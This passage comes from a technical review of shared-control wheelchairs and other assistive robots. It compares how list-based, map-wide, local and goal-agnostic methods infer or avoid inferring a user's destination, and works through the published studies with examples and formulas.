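The measure is lenient, however, because it compares each predicted point with the nearest point anywhere on the recorded route. A path that stops too early or runs past the place where the driver stopped can still score well. The drivers were also able-bodied and had no help from the software, so although the test shows that the software could predict where they went, it does not show whether the software would have helped them get there.

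*Learning Mobility Aid Assistance via Decoupled Observation Models* (2018), a follow-up from the Sydney group, keeps the moving window but handles evidence from the user separately from evidence from the surroundings. In *Increased Task Perception for Adaptable Human-Robot Collaboration*, Poon (2018) describes a version in which one model marks where people tend to drive in similar scenes and another marks where the joystick is pointing. The software combines the two maps and plans across the combined map.

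Poon gives the surroundings more weight because the people who demonstrate the driving are skilled, while those who need the chair may be disabled, inexperienced or tired. If the user's push is poor, the shape of the room can supply the missing information. This works well for an ordinary doorway, but less well when the user wants to do something unusual, because the scene then supports what most people would do there, and the user's push is the only evidence for anything else.

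### Learning the manoeuvres without labels

The Leuven group defined an intention in advance as a path, and the Sydney group defined it as a cell. In *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, Zolotas and Demiris (2021) instead let software find the categories in recorded driving. Eight healthy people aged 25 to 33, all of whom had experience with a robotic wheelchair, drove one manually through three environments, following arrows on a display. The researchers cut the recordings into 8,883 two-second sequences of joystick commands and laser readings from all around the chair.

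A neural network learned to compress each two-second sequence into two parts and rebuild it from them. One part stays constant throughout the sequence and should capture what the driver is doing, such as reversing. The other changes from moment to moment and captures how the driver is doing it. The network clusters only the constant parts, so a fast and a slow reversal can end up in the same cluster.

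Zolotas and Demiris settled on 13 clusters. To see what the clusters meant, they automatically labelled the sequences with six manoeuvres (driving forward, reversing, turning left or right on the spot, and turning left or right while moving forward), each in a wide or narrow space. One cluster matched reversing, another matched turning left on the spot, and a third matched turning right on the spot. In an environment absent from the network's training data, a simple classifier using the learned representation labelled 82.3 percent of sequences correctly, compared with 56.3 percent for a neural network trained directly on the labels.

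The labels came from how the chair moved during the same two seconds, so the accuracy measures how well the software recognized a manoeuvre already under way. It is a weaker measure of whether the software could predict what the driver would do next.

Zolotas and Demiris also examined how often their shared control method would have intervened by mistake. Nobody had received assistance during the drives, so they replayed the recordings to find when the method would have intervened. The drivers were experienced and had hit nothing, so the researchers counted every intervention as wrong.

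They compared three ways of predicting the chair's movement. The simplest assumed that the chair would keep its present speed and rate of turn, so it would predict a crash even when a driver heading for a wall was about to turn. Wrong interventions were significantly less common with the clustering method than with this simple prediction in all three environments (p ≤ 0.01), and so they were with a learned model that had no clusters. The clustering method was significantly better than that model in only one environment (p ≤ 0.05). Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how people drive, and little can be credited to discovering categories of intention.

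A chair that never intervened would have scored perfectly on this measure. The result supports the claim that learned predictions interfere less often, which is valuable to a user whose destination is unlisted. But nobody in the study needed help, so it could not show whether the chair would still intervene when it should.

### What the user gains, and what they have to do alone

Inferring local intentions solves the central problem for the user who wants the window. In the Sydney grid, the window, two metres away at +10 degrees, falls in the cell 39 rows ahead and 7 to the right. The system treats that cell like any other with training data. The door is six metres away, outside the grid, so nothing makes the chair keep returning to it.

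Mistakes also don't last as long as when a chair wrongly infers that the user is heading for a listed door. The Sydney chair takes half a second to produce a new path, and at the woman's assisted speed it travels about 40 centimetres in that time. If the chair misread one shaky push by chance, the next path will probably correct the error.

But the chair has more trouble choosing among many neighboring paths when the user's hand is unsteady. If it considers a path in every direction and uses the scoring rule from the window example, with its typical error of 25 degrees, the path towards the door is still 74 percent as probable as the path towards the window after one push towards the window. It takes ten pushes to bring this down to 5 percent. By then, a chair that has to transfer its probabilities to new paths at every step may have lost the information from the first pushes.

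The user must also do all the navigation. A chair that senses only two and a half metres ahead can steer round a table, but it cannot detect that a corridor ends in a locked door beyond that range, or that the lift is the other way. Poon and colleagues accept that a series of good short paths may not make a good route. They designed their chair for people who, apart from their limited mobility, can live independently. Someone with Alzheimer's disease who forgets the way needs a chair that can navigate to a known destination. Someone who can give only a few commands per trip may need one too, because the Sydney chair moves only while the user holds the joystick.

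### A smaller closed world

Local systems still assume that the manoeuvre the user wants is among their candidates, which are 144 paths in the Leuven system and the cells in the Sydney system. If it isn't, the software will again favor the candidate that fits best, however poorly it fits.

These designs leave out some things a user may want to do. The Leuven paths are all collision-free, so none of them would let a user nudge a swing door open with the footrests. The Sydney grid covers only the area in front of the chair, because the chair has no sensors at the back, so it doesn't help a user who has driven up to a desk and wants to reverse away. Each grid cell specifies a position but not a direction to face. The chair derives its final heading from the expert's paths to similar points, which may leave someone beside the window facing along the wall.

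Gaps in the training data are harder to see. To save time, Poon and colleagues made the software ignore every cell where none of the expert's paths had ended. When the expert drove straight on, the path ended at the edge of the grid, so cells in the middle received examples only when the expert stopped, turned sharply or went out of sight round a corner. The expert's task was to drive through the whole home rather than stop at its windows and desks. The software might therefore never consider the cell in front of our user's window. The chair would then plan a path past the window, and the user would have to let go of the joystick at the right moment.

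Misreading a push is a chance error, but a missing manoeuvre leads to the same wrong suggestion each time the chair replans, every half second. A missing manoeuvre is at least easier to fix than a missing destination. One recording of someone backing away from a desk could help at every desk in every building, provided the chair had the sensors for it, while adding the storeroom to the six-destination chair would help only with trips to that storeroom.

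## A wheelchair for which every point on the map is a possible goal

Someone who can send only a few commands a minute needs a wheelchair that finds its own way, and usually has to choose the destination from a short list. Sinyukov and Padır kept the automatic driving but replaced the list with the whole map, so the user can pick any spot marked as free floor. They call the method NoVeLTI, for navigation via a low-throughput interface, which is a device that conveys little information per minute, such as a single switch or a brain-signal reader. Sinyukov first described the method in his 2017 dissertation, *Semi-autonomous robotic wheelchair controlled with low throughput human-machine interfaces*.

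### Picking a region instead of a place

The screen shows a floor plan in four colors. The user finds the color that covers their destination and sends the matching command. The software then updates the probability that each 10-centimetre-square cell on the map is the destination, and the chair sets off towards a new waypoint. Meanwhile, the software divides the map again and the user makes another choice. This continues until one cell is almost certainly the destination and the chair has reached it.

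The device may misread a command, so the software needs to know how often it does. An interface matrix, measured beforehand in repeated trials, gives the probability of each reading for each command the user might have intended. If the device reads command $d$, the probability of cell $x$ changes as follows:

$$p_{k+1}(x) = \frac{P(d \mid r(x))\; p_k(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(d \mid r(x'))\; p_k(x')}$$

Here $k$ is the number of choices, $r(x)$ is the region containing $x$ in the current division, and the sum is over all free cells. Suppose the four regions each hold 25 percent of the probability, and the device reads 70 percent of commands correctly and mistakes the rest equally often for each of the other three. If it reads "red", the probability of every red cell is multiplied by 2.8 and that of every other cell by 0.4. The red region now holds 70 percent of the probability. In the next division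 each color again covers a quarter of the probability, so the old red region takes up nearly three of the four colors.

This evidence is better than a joystick push, which in the window example was also consistent with the door being the goal. In NoVeLTI, naming the region that contains the window counts as evidence against the door, unless the door is in the same region. In that case, later divisions separate the two.

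The method depends on an interface matrix that reflects how often errors occur. If the matrix gives errors a probability of zero and the user picks the wrong color by accident, the probability of the true destination drops to zero and no later choice can raise it.

### What the longer list costs

The map in the simulations measured 500 by 370 cells, so it had at most 185,000 possible goals, fewer if you exclude walls. Picking one of 185,000 equally likely cells takes about 17.5 bits. Each choice among four regions provides at most two bits, so the user needs at least nine choices, even if the device makes no mistakes. With six destinations, as on the Sydney chair's learned list, two choices are enough.

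Errors widen the gap in the number of choices needed. At 70 percent accuracy, with the errors spread evenly across the wrong options, a four-way choice conveys at most 0.64 bits on average. Selecting a point on the full map then takes roughly 27 choices, while selecting one of the six destinations takes about four.

Much of this information specifies the destination more precisely than the user may need at first. The same map contains 1,850 one-metre squares, and six error-free choices can pick out one of them. The last three choices only determine where in that square the chair should stop.

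A prior, meaning the probabilities before the first choice, can shorten the process by favoring places the user often visits, and unlike a list, it can do so without excluding anywhere. For example, a designer could put 90 percent of the initial probability on those places and spread the other 10 percent evenly over the map. A cell anywhere else would then start with a tenth of the probability it would have had if all cells had started equal. Making up the difference takes 3.3 bits, or two more error-free choices. Choosing an unusual destination would therefore take a few seconds longer, whereas the user of the Sydney chair could not reach the storeroom at all.

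### Setting off before the destination is certain

If the chair waited until it knew the destination, the user would have to sit through the whole selection and then the whole drive. NoVeLTI overlaps the two. After each choice, the software can pick the waypoint with the lowest expected distance to the destination:

$$\tilde C(A) = \sum_i d(A, B_i)\; p(B_i), \qquad A^* = \arg\min_{A \in R} \tilde C(A)$$

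$B_i$ runs over every free cell, $d$ is the length of the shortest route around obstacles, and $R$ is the set of cells the chair can reach before the next choice. Hindsight optimization takes the same kind of average over its listed goals. In a straight corridor, the rule moves the chair to the point with half of the probability on each side, so the chair goes left if 70 percent of the probability lies to its left.

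Driving while the user is still choosing saves the most time when choosing and driving take about equally long. Eight choices at three seconds each take 24 seconds, and a chair moving at half a metre a second covers 12 metres in that time. For a destination 12 metres away, choosing first and then driving takes 48 seconds, while a chair that happened to drive the right way from the start would need about 24.

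Sinyukov and Padır compared five ways of choosing the waypoint in a simulation where the chair moved at three metres a second and received one choice a second. The simulated user always named the right region, and the device read it correctly either every time or 70 percent of the time. They ran 16 trips on each of three routes for each combination of settings. The software counted the goal as found once a single cell reached 99 percent.

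The two slowest methods were waiting for certainty and heading for the most probable cell within immediate reach, the latter probably because it ignores everything further away. With a perfect device, the expected-distance rule was fastest, excluding calculation time. On one route it was 20 percent faster than a simpler rule, which heads for the free cell nearest the centre of gravity of the probabilities. When the device was 70 percent accurate, the two rules did about equally well. The shape of the colored regions made no apparent difference, but three routes are too few to be sure.

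### In a real wheelchair

For the tests on a real chair, Sinyukov and Padır used the simpler rule because it was quicker to calculate. They fitted a commercial wheelchair with two laser scanners and built a test environment of 27 by 17 metres. The chair's top speed was half a metre a second. The user pressed a key every three seconds to make a choice, and the software was programmed to misread some of the key presses. They recorded more than 250 trips, but the only user was the system's designer, so the tests show that the method can work but provide little evidence of how other people would manage.

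At 94 percent accuracy, the software identified the destination before the chair arrived on all but one of the longer trips. At 70 percent, identification took two to four times as long, so the chair often arrived first and then moved around near the goal for 20 to 100 seconds while the user kept choosing. The slower identification fits the number of choices needed to single out one of up to 45,900 cells on the map, which averages at least ten at 94 percent accuracy and 24 at 70 percent, or about 30 and 72 seconds. On the longer routes, the chair's path was still almost the shortest possible, especially at the higher accuracy. On a short route, starting before the destination was identified caused needless movement.

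Sinyukov and Padır also tried a prior with a bell-shaped peak of probability at each of several popular places. It halved the time needed to identify the destination, and the designer found the chair much easier to use. But two of the trips took longer overall because many of the popular places were in one corner of the map. The chair first turned towards that corner and changed course only after the user had made a couple of choices. A prior can send the chair the wrong way, as a short list can, but here the user's next choices correct the error.

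Finding the destination on the screen was hardest for the user. The colored map did not mark it, so the designer had to work out from the shapes of the walls which color covered it. Sinyukov and Padır enlarged the likely area and smoothed the probabilities near the borders between regions, which made the first choices easier but usually slowed identification. Even so, choosing sometimes "felt like fighting". A user with poor eyesight or difficulty reading maps might do better with a list of six names.

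Later studies included more people. *Implementation of a shared control system for brain-controlled wheelchair navigation* (Luo, 2018) reports an average success rate of 90 percent for people who used four commands from a simulated brain interface. A 25-metre route took about 60 seconds, less than half of which was spent driving, at one metre a second. Luo then tested an extended version, described in *Novelti 2.0*, with ten people in a real wheelchair indoors. On routes longer than 20 metres, they needed half as much time and half as many commands as when they steered, and they rated the workload lower.

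### Guessing the goal from steering commands

NoVeLTI requires the user to have a destination in mind and to keep pointing it out. *Robot Trajectron V2* cites early studies that found this inefficient, because wheelchair users often decide on a path in response to what happens around them. In *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation*, Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues (2024) instead infer the goal from ordinary steering commands, while still treating every reachable position on a saved map as a possible goal. They built the system for a remotely operated household robot, not a wheelchair.

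For each position $g$, the software compares the user's velocity command $v_t$ with $w_g$, the velocity at which a route planner would set off towards $g$:

$$P(g \mid v_t) \propto e^{-\lVert w_g - v_t \rVert}$$

The closer the two velocities, the more probable the position. The software multiplies each position's values over a fixed number of recent commands, then divides by the total for the whole map. Older commands drop out, so a misread command affects the result only temporarily. Calculating every position separately would take too long during a drive, so Muraoka and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the whole probability map at once.

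Steering reveals direction much better than distance. Every position beyond a doorway may call for the same first move, which leaves many positions with nearly the same probability. The software keeps those whose probability exceeds 95 percent of the difference between the highest and lowest values on the map, and takes the one nearest the robot as the goal. If the user is heading for something further away, the chosen goal should move ahead as they keep steering.

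The software's confidence in that goal, $g_t$, is

$$c = 4 \times \frac{P(g_t)}{\sum_{g \in K} P(g)}$$

where $K$ is the set of positions it kept. The confidence is also the robot's share of control, which leaves the user a control authority of $1 - c$. Once the positions in $K$ are nearly tied, $c$ is about four divided by their number. With 40 positions, the user has an authority of 0.9, and with five, 0.2. At the start of a trip the probabilities are almost flat. By the 95 percent rule, every position on the map qualifies until the best is about twice as probable as the worst, so the robot hardly helps. Muraoka and colleagues found that some collisions happened just after the start for this reason.

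They tested the system on one route, from a living-room table to a refrigerator. The user gave one command a second, and in some conditions could choose only among four or eight directions, with a share of the commands deliberately misread. A program first generated the commands in simulation, with five runs per condition. Ten people then drove the real robot using a joystick or on-screen buttons, not brain signals. Each cell in the table gives the result without assistance, then with it.

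| Directions and accuracy | Simulation: collisions | Simulation: seconds | People: success | People: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction, 100% | 0 / 0 | 21.7 / 24.4 | 100% / 100% | 23.8 / 26.1 |
| Four, 100% | 1.8 / 0 | 27.2 / 26.0 | 100% / 100% | 25.6 / 32.3 |
| Four, 80% | 3.8 / 0 | 38.6 / 31.1 | 20% / 90% | 42.8 / 45.1 |
| Four, 70% | 6.8 / 0 | 52.1 / 34.1 | not tested | not tested |

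Success meant reaching the refrigerator without a collision, and the times for people cover only successful trips. The assistance helped a lot when the commands were coarse and unreliable, but slowed people down when they were not. Nobody had entered the refrigerator as a goal, so the robot helped people reach a place that was not on any list. But a test with a single destination cannot show how often the method would choose the wrong destination.

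When the robot's movement differed from their command, some participants thought the robot had misread it, so they pushed the opposite way. As in the window example, the software would treat such a correction as evidence about the destination. Muraoka and colleagues expect practice to reduce the problem.

Predicting a goal from the whole map can be as accurate as choosing from a list. In *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) had five people drive a simulated warehouse robot to areas where they picked up objects. The researchers then ran the recorded drives through two prediction methods, one that rated every cell of the map and one that had a list of the four relevant areas. After first predicting the right area, the map-wide method kept that prediction for a median of 100 percent of the remaining drive, compared with 87 percent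 for the list method. The gap was widest when an instruction sent the driver to a different area partway. On direct drives, the list method settled on a prediction about 64 seconds before arrival and the map-wide method about 56 seconds before, a difference that could be chance with five drivers. Contreras and colleagues credit the steadier predictions to the gradual way the map-wide method raises and lowers its estimates, so considering every cell may not itself have helped. The robot also did not assist anyone during the drives.

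### What a complete map still leaves out

If every free cell is a possible goal, places between the listed ones are included, so the window is as valid a goal as the door. The system still makes a closed-world assumption, because the user's destination must be a free cell on the saved map.

An unmapped room has no cells. A NoVeLTI user who wants to go there can keep choosing the region closest to it, which should bring the chair to the nearest mapped floor, perhaps just outside the room. In Muraoka and colleagues' system, steering towards the room would raise the probability of mapped positions in the same direction. The system calculates its confidence by comparing those positions only with one another, so the robot could take a larger share of control even though none of them was the user's goal. Contreras and colleagues start unknown cells at a belief of zero, but their method adds evidence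 from the robot's movement instead of multiplying by it, so the belief can still rise.

Some places in a mapped room are still missing from the possible goals. Sinyukov and Padır enlarge the obstacles on the map so that the software can treat the chair as a single point. This keeps the chair's body clear of walls, but it would probably also block the space under a desk.

NoVeLTI could include an option for destinations that are not on the map, though Sinyukov and Padır did not propose one. The screen could show a box labelled "somewhere else" beside the map, colored along with the regions and treated as one more possible goal. If this goal started with a probability of 1 percent, four error-free choices would single it out, and the chair could then stop or offer direct steering. The user would choose it deliberately, so the software would not have to infer "none of these" from unsteady pushes,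 as it did in the joystick example.

A walking companion has no fixed cell either. Sinyukov and Padır assume that the destination changes slowly, but a companion strolling at half a metre a second may be 12 metres away by the time eight three-second choices have identified where they were. Following a person requires a separate tracking function. Moustris and Tzafestas (2026) built one for a robot that stays in front of a walking user without a map and infers the user's intention where the path branches. A second box on the NoVeLTI screen could start such a function.

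The original NoVeLTI was also designed to accept any final heading, to avoid unnecessary turning, so a user who reached the window might be facing the opposite wall. In Luo's 2018 version, the user chooses a heading after the chair arrives, and the chair then turns to it. In the later trial with ten people, the chair came within about five degrees of the intended direction. Selecting one of 72 headings spaced five degrees apart takes at least four more choices, even if the user makes no errors.

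## Assistance that is never told a goal

Researchers call assistance goal-agnostic when the software does not represent where the user is going, whether as an entry on a list, a path or a point on a map. Such software cannot pick the wrong destination because it does not pick one at all.

Many papers also call goal-agnostic systems model-free, but the terms mean different things. A model-free system learns from trial and feedback, without a built-in model of how the machine or the user behaves. Argall's safety check, for example, is goal-agnostic because it needs no destination, but it is not model-free because it uses a model of the chair's motion to project the current command three seconds ahead.

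In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine describe a program that learns to assist by trial and error, with no model of the machine or the user. One version still chooses the user's goal from a known list, so it would have the same trouble with an off-list destination as the chair in the window example.

### Wheelchairs that only prevent collisions

The simplest way for a wheelchair to help without knowing the user's goal is to stop before it hits something and otherwise obey the user. In *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013) tested a wheelchair of this kind designed for care homes. They estimate that 65 percent of older people in Canadian institutions have a cognitive impairment, and note that many institutions ban powered wheelchairs for fear of accidents.

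A stereo camera on the front of the chair measures distances. The software divides the image into left, centre and right, and blocks movement towards any part where an obstacle is too close. If the chair stays blocked for about two seconds, the software plays an audio prompt to turn left or right, towards the side with more free space.

The researchers drove the chair at walls, walking frames, canes and people 100 times, at a slow 0.16 metres a second, and it stopped every time. They then enrolled five care home residents, and two finished the trial, a 69-year-old with a mild cognitive impairment and a 62-year-old with a moderate one. Each drove an obstacle course once a day for ten days, five with the system and five without.

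The first participant made one of ten right turns without a collision when driving alone, and all ten with the system. Their collision-free left turns fell from eight to seven. The second participant's collision-free straight stretches rose from seven to ten out of ten. Both found driving less demanding with the system, but neither finished the course faster. The first participant followed 76 percent of the spoken suggestions, and the second followed 56 percent.

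How and colleagues planned to vary the order of the two conditions, but the participants who started with the system dropped out. The two who finished had both driven without it first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

This chair would treat a trip to the window like any other, but the user would have to do all the steering. In the tests it stopped with its footrests about 40 centimetres from the object, so, like other plain safety layers, it would keep a user from getting their knees under a desk.

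The software also cannot plan a detour, because it compares free space without considering where it leads. Suppose a long table blocks the way to the window. The table touches the wall on the left and leaves a gap on the right, but the camera picks up more open floor on the left, so the chair stops and suggests turning left. The user follows the table to the wall, has to stop again, and must turn back past the first stopping place to reach the gap.

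How and colleagues summarize a trial of another chair, CARMEN, in which eighteen adults with physical or cognitive disabilities drove through a household course. Some could not finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it also shared the steering. Shared steering was generally more efficient too, except for users with high cognitive ability, who may have resisted the help.

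### Crossing a crowd without a goal

In a crowd, a chair that blocks every risky command may hardly move. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* gives the example of a robot facing people waiting for a lift. Its operator hears the lift coming and steers straight ahead because the crowd is about to clear. A collision guard ignores that command, so the robot swerves towards the edge of the hallway and gets caught between the pedestrians and the lift.

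That paper's proposal is to predict the movements of the user, the chair and the crowd together. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, gives the mathematics:

$$p(h, r, c \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(h, r)\; p(h \mid z)\; p(r, c \mid z)$$

Here $h$ is the path the user wants, $r$ is the chair's path, $c$ is the paths of the other people, and $z$ is everything measured so far. The last factor is high when the chair's path is safe and efficient given how people are likely to move. The factor $\psi$ rises as the chair's path gets closer to the one the user wants. The software finds the most probable combination of $h$, $r$ and $c$ and drives the chair along $r$, without needing a final destination.

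Like Poon and colleagues, Trautman objects that linear blending, the usual weighted sum, can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose an obstacle covers the directions from −15 to +15 degrees. The planner assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing on the right, at +30, and 0.4 to passing on the left, at −30, so it steers right. The user steers left, at −25. If the user's control authority is 0.5, the blended command is +2.5, which steers the chair into the obstacle. Any authority between about 0.27 and 0.82 causes a collision. Below that range the chair overrides the user's safe choice, and above it the user gets little help.

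Trautman's method keeps both of the planner's routes. If a difference of 20 degrees between user and chair counts as one standard deviation, the left-hand route becomes about 28 times as probable as the right-hand one, which the planner initially preferred. The chair passes on the left, close to where the user was steering.

Trautman proves that linear blending is in general suboptimal when either the user or the planner has more than one likely path. He also objects to a common refinement because it counts the user's commands as evidence twice, first when the planner infers a goal from them and again when the software averages the plan with them.

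The method does not need to be told the user's goal, but it does need models of the user, the chair and the crowd. Trautman's 2015 paper contains no experiments, and the examples in the later one are thought experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2*, other researchers have since applied the framework to wheelchairs.

It is also limited to the paths its planner considers possible. According to the later paper, one advantage is that the software ignores a startled driver who jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic, because no safe path leads there. But if a wheelchair's planner treated the space under a desk as blocked, the software would also ignore a user who wanted to park there.

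### Learning to help from points

A learned helper is a program trained to correct the user's commands. Reddy and colleagues train theirs by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives points for the results, and gradually learns how many future points to expect from each action in each situation.

They describe three versions, none of which has a built-in model of how the machine moves:

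- **Known goals and a known user.** The helper has a list of goals and a model of how the user steers towards each one, and infers the goal with Bayes' rule.
- **Known goals only.** The helper has the list, but a neural network learns from recorded examples to predict the goal from the user's commands.
- **Neither.** The user's command goes into the network like another sensor reading, and the helper learns which responses to it earn points.

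Taking the action with the most expected points would often mean ignoring the user. The helper instead takes the action closest to the user's command among all those that are good enough:

$$Q'(s, a) \;\ge\; (1 - \tau)\; Q'(s, a^*)$$

$Q'(s,a)$ is the helper's estimate of how many more points action $a$ will earn in situation $s$ than the worst action. The best action is $a^*$, and $\tau$ is a tolerance from 0 to 1. If the best action is worth 10 points more than the worst and the tolerance is 0.6, the rule allows any action worth at least 4 points more than the worst. A tolerance of 1 allows every user command, and a tolerance of 0 allows only the best action. The rule avoids Trautman's problem of averaging a left turn and a right turn because it selects a single action that meets the threshold.

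The version without a goal list is never told the user's goal in advance, but it still needs feedback from the user. Part of its reward is general, such as penalties for moving too fast or tilting. The rest depends on whether the user got what they wanted, which they might indicate by pressing a button at the end of each trip.

Training the helper on a wheelchair could take a long time. With simulated users, it trained for between 236 and 800 rounds of a computer game. Someone who made ten trips a day would need 24 to 80 days to make that many trips. Reddy and colleagues shortened the process for real people by first training the helper without a user.

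The game was Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags moved from round to round, and the helper did not receive their position. A simulated pilot that was slow to change commands landed correctly in 15 percent of rounds alone and 29 percent with help, and its crashes fell from 75 to 19 percent. Flying alone, the helper landed correctly in only 3 percent of rounds, so it depended on the pilot's commands to find the site. Twelve human players also landed significantly more often with help (F(1,11) = 165, p < 0.0001), though they found the helper somewhat inconsistent and slow to descend.

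When the simulated pilot's goal was on a known list, the versions that inferred the goal still did better than the version without a list.

Four people then flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. Assistance significantly increased their success (F(1,3) = 44, p < 0.01), but the helper was given more information about the goal than in the game. It received the pad's position and was penalized for being far from it, so only the camera's direction was unknown. It also took full control whenever the person released the keys. Someone who wanted to land on the floor beside the pad would have had to keep pressing keys to stop the drone from flying to the pad.

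### The smallest correction that keeps the user safe

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, removed the user's feedback as well. Their helper adds a correction $a_r$ to the user's command $a_h$, and training looks for the smallest corrections that meet a general standard:

$$\text{minimize } \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad J > d$$

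$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_r \rVert$ is the average size of the correction, $J$ is the expected total of general points, and $d$ is the minimum acceptable total. The points reward things that matter whatever the goal, mainly not crashing. The correction must be kept small because a helper that cancelled every command and left a car parked would also prevent collisions.

This kind of training takes too many attempts for a person to sit through. Schaff and Walter recorded novices, trained a neural network to imitate each one, and then trained the helper with the imitations. They tested it with 16 people playing the game Lunar Lander. With help, the players landed successfully in 90 percent of rounds on average.

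The same participants also had to fly the spacecraft to a floating target, sometimes in a top corner of the screen. The helper had not trained on this task and received no information about it, yet it significantly improved everyone's success rate (p ≤ 0.004). This task comes close to testing an off-list destination.

Results with a simulated drone were weaker. With help, 11 of the 16 people crashed significantly less often, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The helper often overrode people's commands in order to level the drone, and they ran out of time.

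The choice of training partner could make this much worse. The table shows how a simulated pilot with slow reactions did with drone helpers trained with different partners.

| Helper's training partner | Reached the target | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 68% | 23% |
| Pilot with slow reactions | 6% | 1% |
| Pilot who made random errors | 70% | 20% |
| Imitations of novices | 69% | 20% |

The helper trained with a slow pilot almost eliminated crashes, but it did so by keeping the drone so stable that it rarely got anywhere. A helper like this would score very well in a wheelchair trial that counted only collisions.

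These results may also overstate how much goal-agnostic assistance would help wheelchair users. A spacecraft or drone can crash within seconds if nobody corrects it, so keeping it level is useful wherever the pilot is going. A wheelchair on a flat floor stays still when left alone, so its user is more likely to need help with things that depend on the destination, such as lining up with a particular door.

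*PulseRide* (2025) does not need a goal because it assists a wheelchair user only with propulsion. It uses reinforcement learning to decide when to assist and for how long, in order to control how hard the user exerts themselves. The user steers and stops the chair, and the system can neither brake nor reverse. The user can therefore drive to a window that is missing from a list of goals, but someone who cannot steer there gets no help with steering.

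### Copying what experts do

Newer helpers learn from recordings of skilled driving instead of from points. The helper in *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the software adds random noise to an expert's commands, and the network learns to remove it.

The software assists by adding some noise to the user's command and then having the network remove noise step by step, which brings the command closer to what experts did in the same situation. The more noise the software adds, the less of the user's command survives. The command passes unchanged if no noise is added, but at the maximum none of it remains, and the software produces an expert command that could be for any of the goals in the recordings.

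The many small steps take time, so Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FlashBack*, trained a second network to do the whole correction in one step, which took about one or two milliseconds. In a test, ten people used a real robot arm to put pegs into holes while watching through a camera at the side. They succeeded in 67 percent of attempts alone and 83 percent with help, and their average time fell from 28 to 24 seconds. The system had learned from 180 demonstrations of the same task, which two operators recorded in an hour.

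*Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) describes a driving system that uses diffusion to hand control from a person to the software. The system gradually adds more noise to the driver's predicted plan and removes that noise in the direction of an expert's plan. Because it never averages two commands, it avoids the problem Trautman described. Once the handover is complete, however, the software drives without using the driver's plan at all.

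Fu and colleagues consider helpers of this general type effective at improving how a person performs individual actions. Such a helper might make a wheelchair's turn through a doorway cleaner, but it would not help someone who cannot find the way to the window.

### Goals hidden in the training

A helper with no list of goals may still favor the destinations in its training data. Yoneda and colleagues say that their expert recordings reflect the goals the experts reached, even though the helper receives no goal. In one illustration, they spread the user's commands over a triangle and cluster the expert commands at its three corners. As the noise increases, the corrected commands gather at the corners, so a user who wanted the middle of the triangle would end up at a corner instead.

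Sun and colleagues give a formula that shows why. For an ideal helper with a fixed set of expert commands $y_i$, the corrected version of the user's command $u$ is

$$D(u) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-(u - y_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2}\; y_i}{\sum_i e^{-(u - y_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the assumed amount of noise in the command. This is an average of the expert commands, weighted by how close each one is to the user's. The weights add up to one over the recorded examples, just as beliefs add up to one over a candidate goal set. The recordings have taken the place of the list.

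In the window example, suppose that all the experts who passed this spot drove to the door at +30 or the desk at −40, in equal numbers. The user steers for the window at +10, and $\sigma$ is 25 degrees. The door's examples get 84 percent of the weight, and the corrected command is +19. Hindsight optimization did almost exactly the same after one push, with an explicit list of goals and a belief of 82 percent. The full correction continues until it reaches the nearest expert command, the door at +30.

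One advantage for the user is that this helper does not accumulate evidence for the door, because it uses only the current situation and command. After three pushes towards the window from the same spot, the weight is still 84 percent, whereas the belief in the earlier example rose to 99 percent.

The remedy is more varied training. If some experts had driven from this spot to the window, the helper would have a command near +10 to copy. Sun and colleagues point out that a helper trained on very uniform demonstrations may reject safe but unusual movements, but that one trained on varied demonstrations has more difficulty telling essential manoeuvres from harmless exploration.

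A helper's reward can also give it information about the goal. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains a helper that, like Schaff and Walter's, adds a correction to the user's command. The helper has no access to the possible goals, but part of its reward is a success signal for the particular task, so it can learn to complete that task without receiving a description of it.

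Some papers use "goal-agnostic" for a method that relies on a set of goals. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the helper replaces the user's command only if its own command would be better for every possible goal. If the possible goals are the door and the desk, this rule protects a user who wants the window. Changing the push from +10 to +30 would be better for the door but worse for the desk, so the helper does nothing. But if the possible goals were the door at +30 and a cupboard at +60, the change would be better for both, and the helper would override the user.

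The rule is safer when the possible goals cover the whole space. In one simulation by McMahan and colleagues, the target could be anywhere within an arm's reach, so the helper could step in only when a command was bad for every such position. In Lunar Lander, participants preferred this helper to one that was always active, and said it gave them more autonomy.

McMahan and colleagues also describe an alternative that uses no goals at all, in which the helper is designed to maximize the number of situations the user can still reach. They note that it usually performs worse than methods that infer a goal. It might also work badly for a wheelchair user at the end of a trip, since someone parked with their knees under a desk has fewer places to go next than someone in the middle of the room.

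### How to find a hidden goal

A wheelchair experiment could show whether a learned helper favors certain destinations. Researchers would train it on trips to the door and the desk, with all goal labels removed, and ask people to drive to the window with and without help. On open floor, a helper without hidden goals should correct their steering to the left about as much as to the right, while one with hidden goals would turn them towards the door on average. The researchers could also train a second helper on the same trips plus some to the window. If only the second one helped people reach the window, the first had learned to drive to particular places rather than to drive well in general.

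The researchers could also run a check without participants by giving the helper random commands in a simulator and recording where the chair ends up. If the chair keeps arriving at the door and the desk, those destinations are part of what the helper learned.

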